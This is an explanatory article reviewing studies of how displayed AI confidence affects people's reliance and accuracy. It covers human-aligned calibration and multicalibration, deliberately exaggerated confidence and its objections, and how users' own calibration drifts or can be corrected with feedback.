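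| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link to check | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | Not clearly different | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | Not clearly different | 65% |

None of the confidence displays clearly changed accuracy, but they did change behaviour. People who saw shading on each word agreed with the AI more often. People who saw a figure for each step clicked the links and searched the web less, although they were also less sure of their final answers. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

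That would be reasonable if the figures separated right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reproduce what current methods provide, and they suspect that the figures were often overconfident. They also estimated uncertainty differently for each display, using the model's internal probabilities for words and its stated figures for steps and whole answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether a detailed display would help if its figures were accurate. It does show that adding a detailed display before its figures are accurate could lead people to check less without getting more answers right.

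## Why the best-calibrated confidence may not be the most useful to show

A calibrated AI's confidence matches its accuracy on average across all its cases, but a person looking at one case usually has evidence of her own. The AI's confidence may be too high or too low for the cases where she is unsure, and she may give it too little weight even when it is correct. Some researchers therefore want to adjust the confidence shown to the person's own confidence, and others have tried deliberately showing miscalibrated confidence.

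### A calibrated AI and a doubtful doctor

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that a sensible person may be unable to make the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated AI. Applied to a doctor who sees an AI's risk estimate from a scan, the argument runs as follows:

1. The doctor has evidence that the AI lacks, because she has also examined the patient. From everything she knows, she forms a rough level of confidence that the patient has the disease.
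2. Her confidence and the AI's figure are both informative. The disease is more common among patients she suspects of having it than among those she is doubtful about, and the AI is calibrated over all patients.
3. Calibration over all patients doesn't guarantee calibration among the patients she is doubtful about. In that group, a higher figure may even go with a lower risk.
4. She treats a higher figure as a stronger reason to act. If she would treat one patient, she would also treat another for whom the AI's figure is higher and her own confidence is the same.

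If the third point applies and the reversal puts patients on opposite sides of her threshold, no rule that fits the fourth point can give the best decisions.

Suppose the AI estimates each of 1,000 patients' risk at either 30% or 70%, and the doctor should treat anyone whose risk is at least 50%.

| Doctor's view | AI's figure | Patients | Patients with the disease | Actual risk | Best decision |
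|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 30% | 100 | 60 | 60% | Treat |
| Doubtful | 70% | 100 | 20 | 20% | Don't treat |
| Suspects disease | 30% | 300 | 60 | 20% | Don't treat |
| Suspects disease | 70% | 500 | 400 | 80% | Treat |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 120 of the 400 patients it puts at 30% have the disease, as do 420 of the 600 it puts at 70%. The doctor's confidence is sensible too, since 57.5% of the patients she suspects have the disease actually have it, compared with 40% of those she doubts have it. Following the AI gives the right decision for 700 patients, while the best decisions are right for 780. The doctor can reach 760 by treating only the patients she suspects have the disease and the AI puts at 70%. To reach 780, she would also have to treat the patients she doubts have the disease when the AI puts them at 30%, but not when it puts them at 70%. Few doctors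 would think of doing this.

This could happen if many of the doubtful cases had metal implants, which can hide a tumour on a scan or create a bright patch that looks like one. A better reading of the same scan might not help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the problem can arise even when the AI reports the exact probability of the event, given all the information available to it.

The argument assumes that the doctor uses only her level of confidence and the AI's figure. If she knew that implants were the reason for her doubt, she could ignore the AI for those patients. The problem is more serious when she can't say why she is doubtful, or hasn't seen enough outcomes to notice the reversal.

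### Human alignment and multicalibration

An AI's figures are aligned with a person's confidence if the event never becomes less frequent when the AI's figure or the person's confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. In symbols, with h for the person's confidence and b for the AI's figure, alignment requires that

P(event | h, b) ≤ P(event | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The maximum alignment error is the largest violation of this condition. It is 0.40 in the example because the disease rate among the doubtful cases falls from 60% to 20% as the AI's figure rises.

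With perfect alignment, the doctor can make the best decisions while treating higher figures as stronger reasons to act. With a maximum alignment error of α, she need not lose more than 2.5α per decision, if a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. This limit can be very loose. In the example it is 1, while the doctor's actual loss is 0.02.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibration within each level of the person's confidence. The doctor records her own view before seeing the AI's figure. The developer then replaces that figure with the observed frequency among past cases with the same figure and the same level of confidence. For doubtful cases, 30% becomes 60% and 70% becomes 20%. For the others, 30% becomes 20% and 70% becomes 80%. A higher figure now means a higher risk whatever the doctor thinks, and treating everyone at 50% or more gives the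 best decision for every group.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero both before and after this correction, so a developer can't use it to show that the new figures are more useful. Multicalibration also has drawbacks. The doctor has to commit to a view first, and she must stop adjusting the figure for her own doubt, because the correction already accounts for it. With four levels of confidence and ten possible figures, the developer has to estimate 40 frequencies instead of ten.

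Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in 15,063 judgments by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities in photos, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments and guessing incomes from census data. People raised their confidence more when the AI's confidence was higher, regardless of their initial confidence, which supports the fourth step of the argument. Alignment was nearly perfect only for the city photos, the only task on which people helped by the AI discriminated better than the AI alone.

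The other tasks fit the theory less well. The average alignment error was 20 times as large for incomes as for paintings. Yet people with AI help almost matched the AI on incomes (an AUC of 0.799 against 0.800) and fell well short of it on paintings (0.820 against 0.867). The four tasks also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much alignment matters.

### A card game with 703 people

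Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this more directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They had people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Each player saw 21 of the cards, guessed and stated a confidence, then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise both. The researchers designed the piles so that the AI was calibrated. For each probability it gave, the share of red cards was higher than that in one pile and lower by the same amount in another.

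The researchers varied alignment by changing which 21 cards people saw. One group saw a random sample, and another saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's figure. In the least aligned group, the sample was biased towards the AI's figure, so if the pile had more red cards than the AI's figure indicated, players tended to see too few of them. A fourth group saw the same kind of biased sample, but with figures that the researchers had multicalibrated using data from 302 of the 703 participants.

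| Cards shown | AI's figures | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Original | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's figure | Original | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's figure | Original | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards the AI's figure | Multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Among the three groups that saw the original figures, the least aligned one had the lowest ECE.

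When a player's first guess was not the more common colour in the pile, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to that colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. Multicalibration had a much smaller effect, raising the share of final guesses that matched the more common colour by about two percentage points, whether or not the first guess had matched it. The odds that this improvement was real were over 100 to 1 when the first guess had matched, but only about 2.6 to 1 when it hadn't.

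The two-point gain is the better estimate of what a developer could achieve by changing the display, because the multicalibrated group saw the same kind of cards as the least aligned group and only the AI's figures differed. The groups behind the 15-point difference also saw different cards. In the least aligned group, the biased cards brought players' views closer to the AI's, even when both were wrong, so the AI gave them less reason to switch. A finer correction might gain more, since this one sorted the figures into just five bins for each level of confidence. But the researchers based their correction on the true share of red cards in each pile, which a developer with only past outcomes wouldn't know.

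The 2023 argument about the best achievable decisions doesn't explain the 15-point difference either. The researchers calculated the highest accuracy players could reach while treating higher figures as stronger evidence, and it barely differed between the groups.

### Learning when to follow the AI

Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience when to follow an AI. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study this using regret, which is how much more a decision maker loses in total than someone who knew the best rule from the start.

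Without alignment, a learner may have to find the best decision separately for every combination of her own confidence and the AI's figure. If there are H levels of confidence, B possible figures and T decisions, her worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, the best rule is a single cut-off on the AI's figure for each level of her confidence, so she needs to learn only H cut-offs. A suitable method then keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T).

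For someone with four levels of confidence and an AI that gives whole percentages from 1% to 100%, that means learning four cut-offs instead of 400 separate decisions. Their worst-case regret is about a tenth as large, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor.

The researchers ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Alignment was never perfect, but the algorithms that assumed it still learned faster than one that didn't on every task except the income task. They needed only a weaker condition, that at each level of the person's confidence, the event becomes more frequent as the AI's figure rises.

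These were algorithms, and people may learn differently. The theory also assumes that the learner finds out the outcome of every decision, but a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Exaggerating the AI's confidence

Multicalibration adjusts the AI's stated confidence so that it is accurate for people with a given level of confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately showed people confidence figures that were too high, reasoning that people often underuse accurate ones.

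The researchers first collected data on how people respond to advice in the four tasks, with 49 to 79 people per task. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and had an ECE of 0.074. People changed their response about half the time.

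Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train two small neural networks. One predicted whether a person would change their response, and the other by how much. They then looked for the adjustment to the advice that would most improve the simulated final responses. It had the form

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

where the log-odds are those of the answer the AI favours, so the adjustment never changes which answer that is. A higher α makes confidence rise faster, and β sets a minimum. With α and β both set to 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%, and no advice appears with less than 73% confidence. The fitted adjustment also had a high minimum, which suggests that people tend to ignore hesitant advice.

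In simulation, the adjustment raised final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers then recruited 50 new Americans for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated advice. Accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks, especially on paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. They also tested those two tasks on people in Britain, without refitting the adjustment:

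| Task | Accuracy of the advice | Gain from exaggeration, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 90% | 8.5 |
| Cities | 87% | 1.7 |
| Both | 89% | 5.2 |

The gain in accuracy for the American and British participants combined is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), but the separate figures for each country are rough because Britain had 50 people per task.

The improvement on paintings makes sense because people had much to gain from following the advice. They were right 64% of the time on their own, and in the first round of data collection they were right only 76% of the time with advice that was 90% accurate. Pushing people to follow an AI helps less when the AI is barely better than they are. That may be why ten extra points of confidence made people's decisions worse in the 2024 city-photo experiments described earlier, where the AI was right 70% of the time and people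 65%.

### Objections to exaggeration

The right amount of exaggeration depends on the user. In the studies described earlier, fact-checkers gave an AI's log-odds a weight of 0.8, while radiologists gave them only 0.26. To offset these weights, an AI that is 80% sure would have to state 85% to the fact-checkers and 99.5% to the radiologists. A radiologist who took 99.5% at face value would greatly overestimate how sure the AI was. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model of the user, and that someone who trusts the AI too much may need to see understated confidence.

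Whether exaggerating the confidence display helps also depends on the decision. The researchers fitted their adjustment to improve answers to questions where both kinds of error were equally bad. If an exaggerated display shows 90% as 96%, a person who relies only on answers with at least a 95% chance of being right would accept one with a 10% chance of being wrong.

Users may also learn to discount exaggerated confidence. Participants never learned whether individual answers were right, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Over months of use, a doctor would see that answers marked 96% were wrong one time in ten and start to discount them. The developer would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect, which would mislead new users even more.

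The most basic objection to showing uncalibrated confidence is that the developer gives users a number it knows to be untrue. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that this can mislead users and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. Still, their results show that users can miss a large benefit when the figure is accurate. A developer could seek the same benefit honestly by keeping the figure accurate and adding advice such as "people who overrule this system are usually wrong", if the records support it. The experiments didn't test whether that works as well.

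### Teaching people to judge uncertainty

People may also learn from an AI's confidence and apply what they learn to decisions they make alone. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested this on 300 novices, who estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They judged 100 images, seeing the right answer after each, and then another 100, seeing the AI's output after each. Finally, they judged 180 images with no help or feedback, for a possible $4 bonus.

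Everyone used the same classifier, which was right on about 94% of the images, but saw its output in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for over four fifths of the images. The third saw only the word "blast" (the cancerous type) or "non-blast". Calibration error in the table is the reliability part of the Brier score.

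| Display | AI's calibration error | People's error before seeing the AI | People's error afterwards | Rise in people's accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 3.8 |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 | Almost unchanged | 3.0 |
| Words only | Not applicable | 0.067 | Almost unchanged | 2.6 |

Only the people who saw the miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated themselves. Accuracy rose in all three groups, with no clear difference between them.

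The novices were far too certain at first. Their average calibration slope was about 0.29, which means that when they gave an outcome a 90% probability, it occurred only about 65% of the time. In the group that saw the AI's original probabilities, the slope rose to 0.55, which raises the 65% to about 77%. The recalibrated AI's high certainty was justified, but novices who copied it would have had no reason to become more cautious.

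People learned to be more cautious in general, but they didn't get better at telling which cells were hard to judge. To check this, the researchers recalibrated each person's judgments from before and after seeing the AI, which removes any uniform shift towards 50%. Any remaining improvement would mean that people had learned to be more certain about the right cells. The remaining improvement was tiny, and it looked no larger in the groups that had seen probabilities than in the group that had seen only words.

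This kind of caution doesn't change decisions with a 50% threshold, but it helps at high or low thresholds. For example, someone who should act only when the chance of cancer is at least 90% would make fewer mistakes if she no longer said "90%" about cells that have a 65% chance of being cancerous.

For a decision made with the AI present, the recalibrated probabilities would be better. If the classifier gives 80% for images that are cancerous 95% of the time, someone who acts only at 90% or above will wrongly hold back. A display designed to teach caution can therefore lead to worse decisions today, while the exaggeration that Vodrahalli and colleagues tested could make people too certain later. A training program could avoid the conflict by using the cautious display only for practice and telling people so. The researchers say that their result doesn't justify secretly misreporting a model's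 uncertainty, and that its calibrated probability should remain available.

The experiment doesn't show how long the lesson lasts, since the final test came in the same session. The lesson would probably fail for people who are already too cautious, because they would need a more confident example.

### When people's confidence drifts towards the AI's

People can adopt an AI's level of confidence even when nobody intends to teach it to them. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people each make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. The participants' own accuracy was about 64% and didn't clearly change between the stages.

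While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's. After the AI was gone, it moved only part of the way back. The drift was about the same whether people took the AI's advice, had equal status with it or only watched it decide. Everyone worked with the AI at some point, so practice may explain part of the change. But a drift towards the AI's confidence also fits what happened to the novices judging blood cells.

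For most participants, the drift made calibration worse. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were already overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its 80% confidence raised theirs further above their own accuracy. A well-calibrated AI can therefore make people overconfident by being more accurate than they are. Like the paralegal who overestimated her own accuracy, they would then set their reliance threshold too high. Among participants who received advice, those with worse calibration rejected more of the AI's correct predictions and had lower final accuracy, though these correlations were modest.

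Telling people after each question whether they were right reduced the drift. With this feedback, the gap between their confidence and the AI's no longer differed clearly between the first and last stages.

### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

If people misjudge their own accuracy, a designer can try to correct that without changing the confidence the AI shows. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to do this in a study of 241 people who predicted incomes without an AI. One group had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong. Another could bet coins on their answers. The third answered 20 questions, was told after each one whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and saw a chart of their calibration at the end.

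Thinking of reasons and receiving feedback both improved calibration compared with a control group, but betting didn't. People found thinking of reasons more mentally demanding, so Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their next experiment, in which 117 people worked with an AI that displayed its confidence.

People who had received feedback were better calibrated. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer with higher confidence. They rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers but accepted just as many of its wrong ones, and they were more accurate overall.

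Some of that gain may have come from practice. The feedback group had answered 20 extra questions and seen the correct answers, while the comparison group had only a few demonstration questions. In the earlier experiment, feedback had also made people more accurate without AI, so better first answers could account for part of the improvement. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same practice questions and correct answers, but show only one group how well their confidence matched their results.

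Giving people feedback on their own confidence requires questions with known answers. A hospital can take these from past cases, but a user with a one-off question has no past cases to use. Where such questions exist, feedback avoids the main problems with exaggeration because it doesn't require a model of how each user responds to advice and lets the AI keep stating its true chance of being right.
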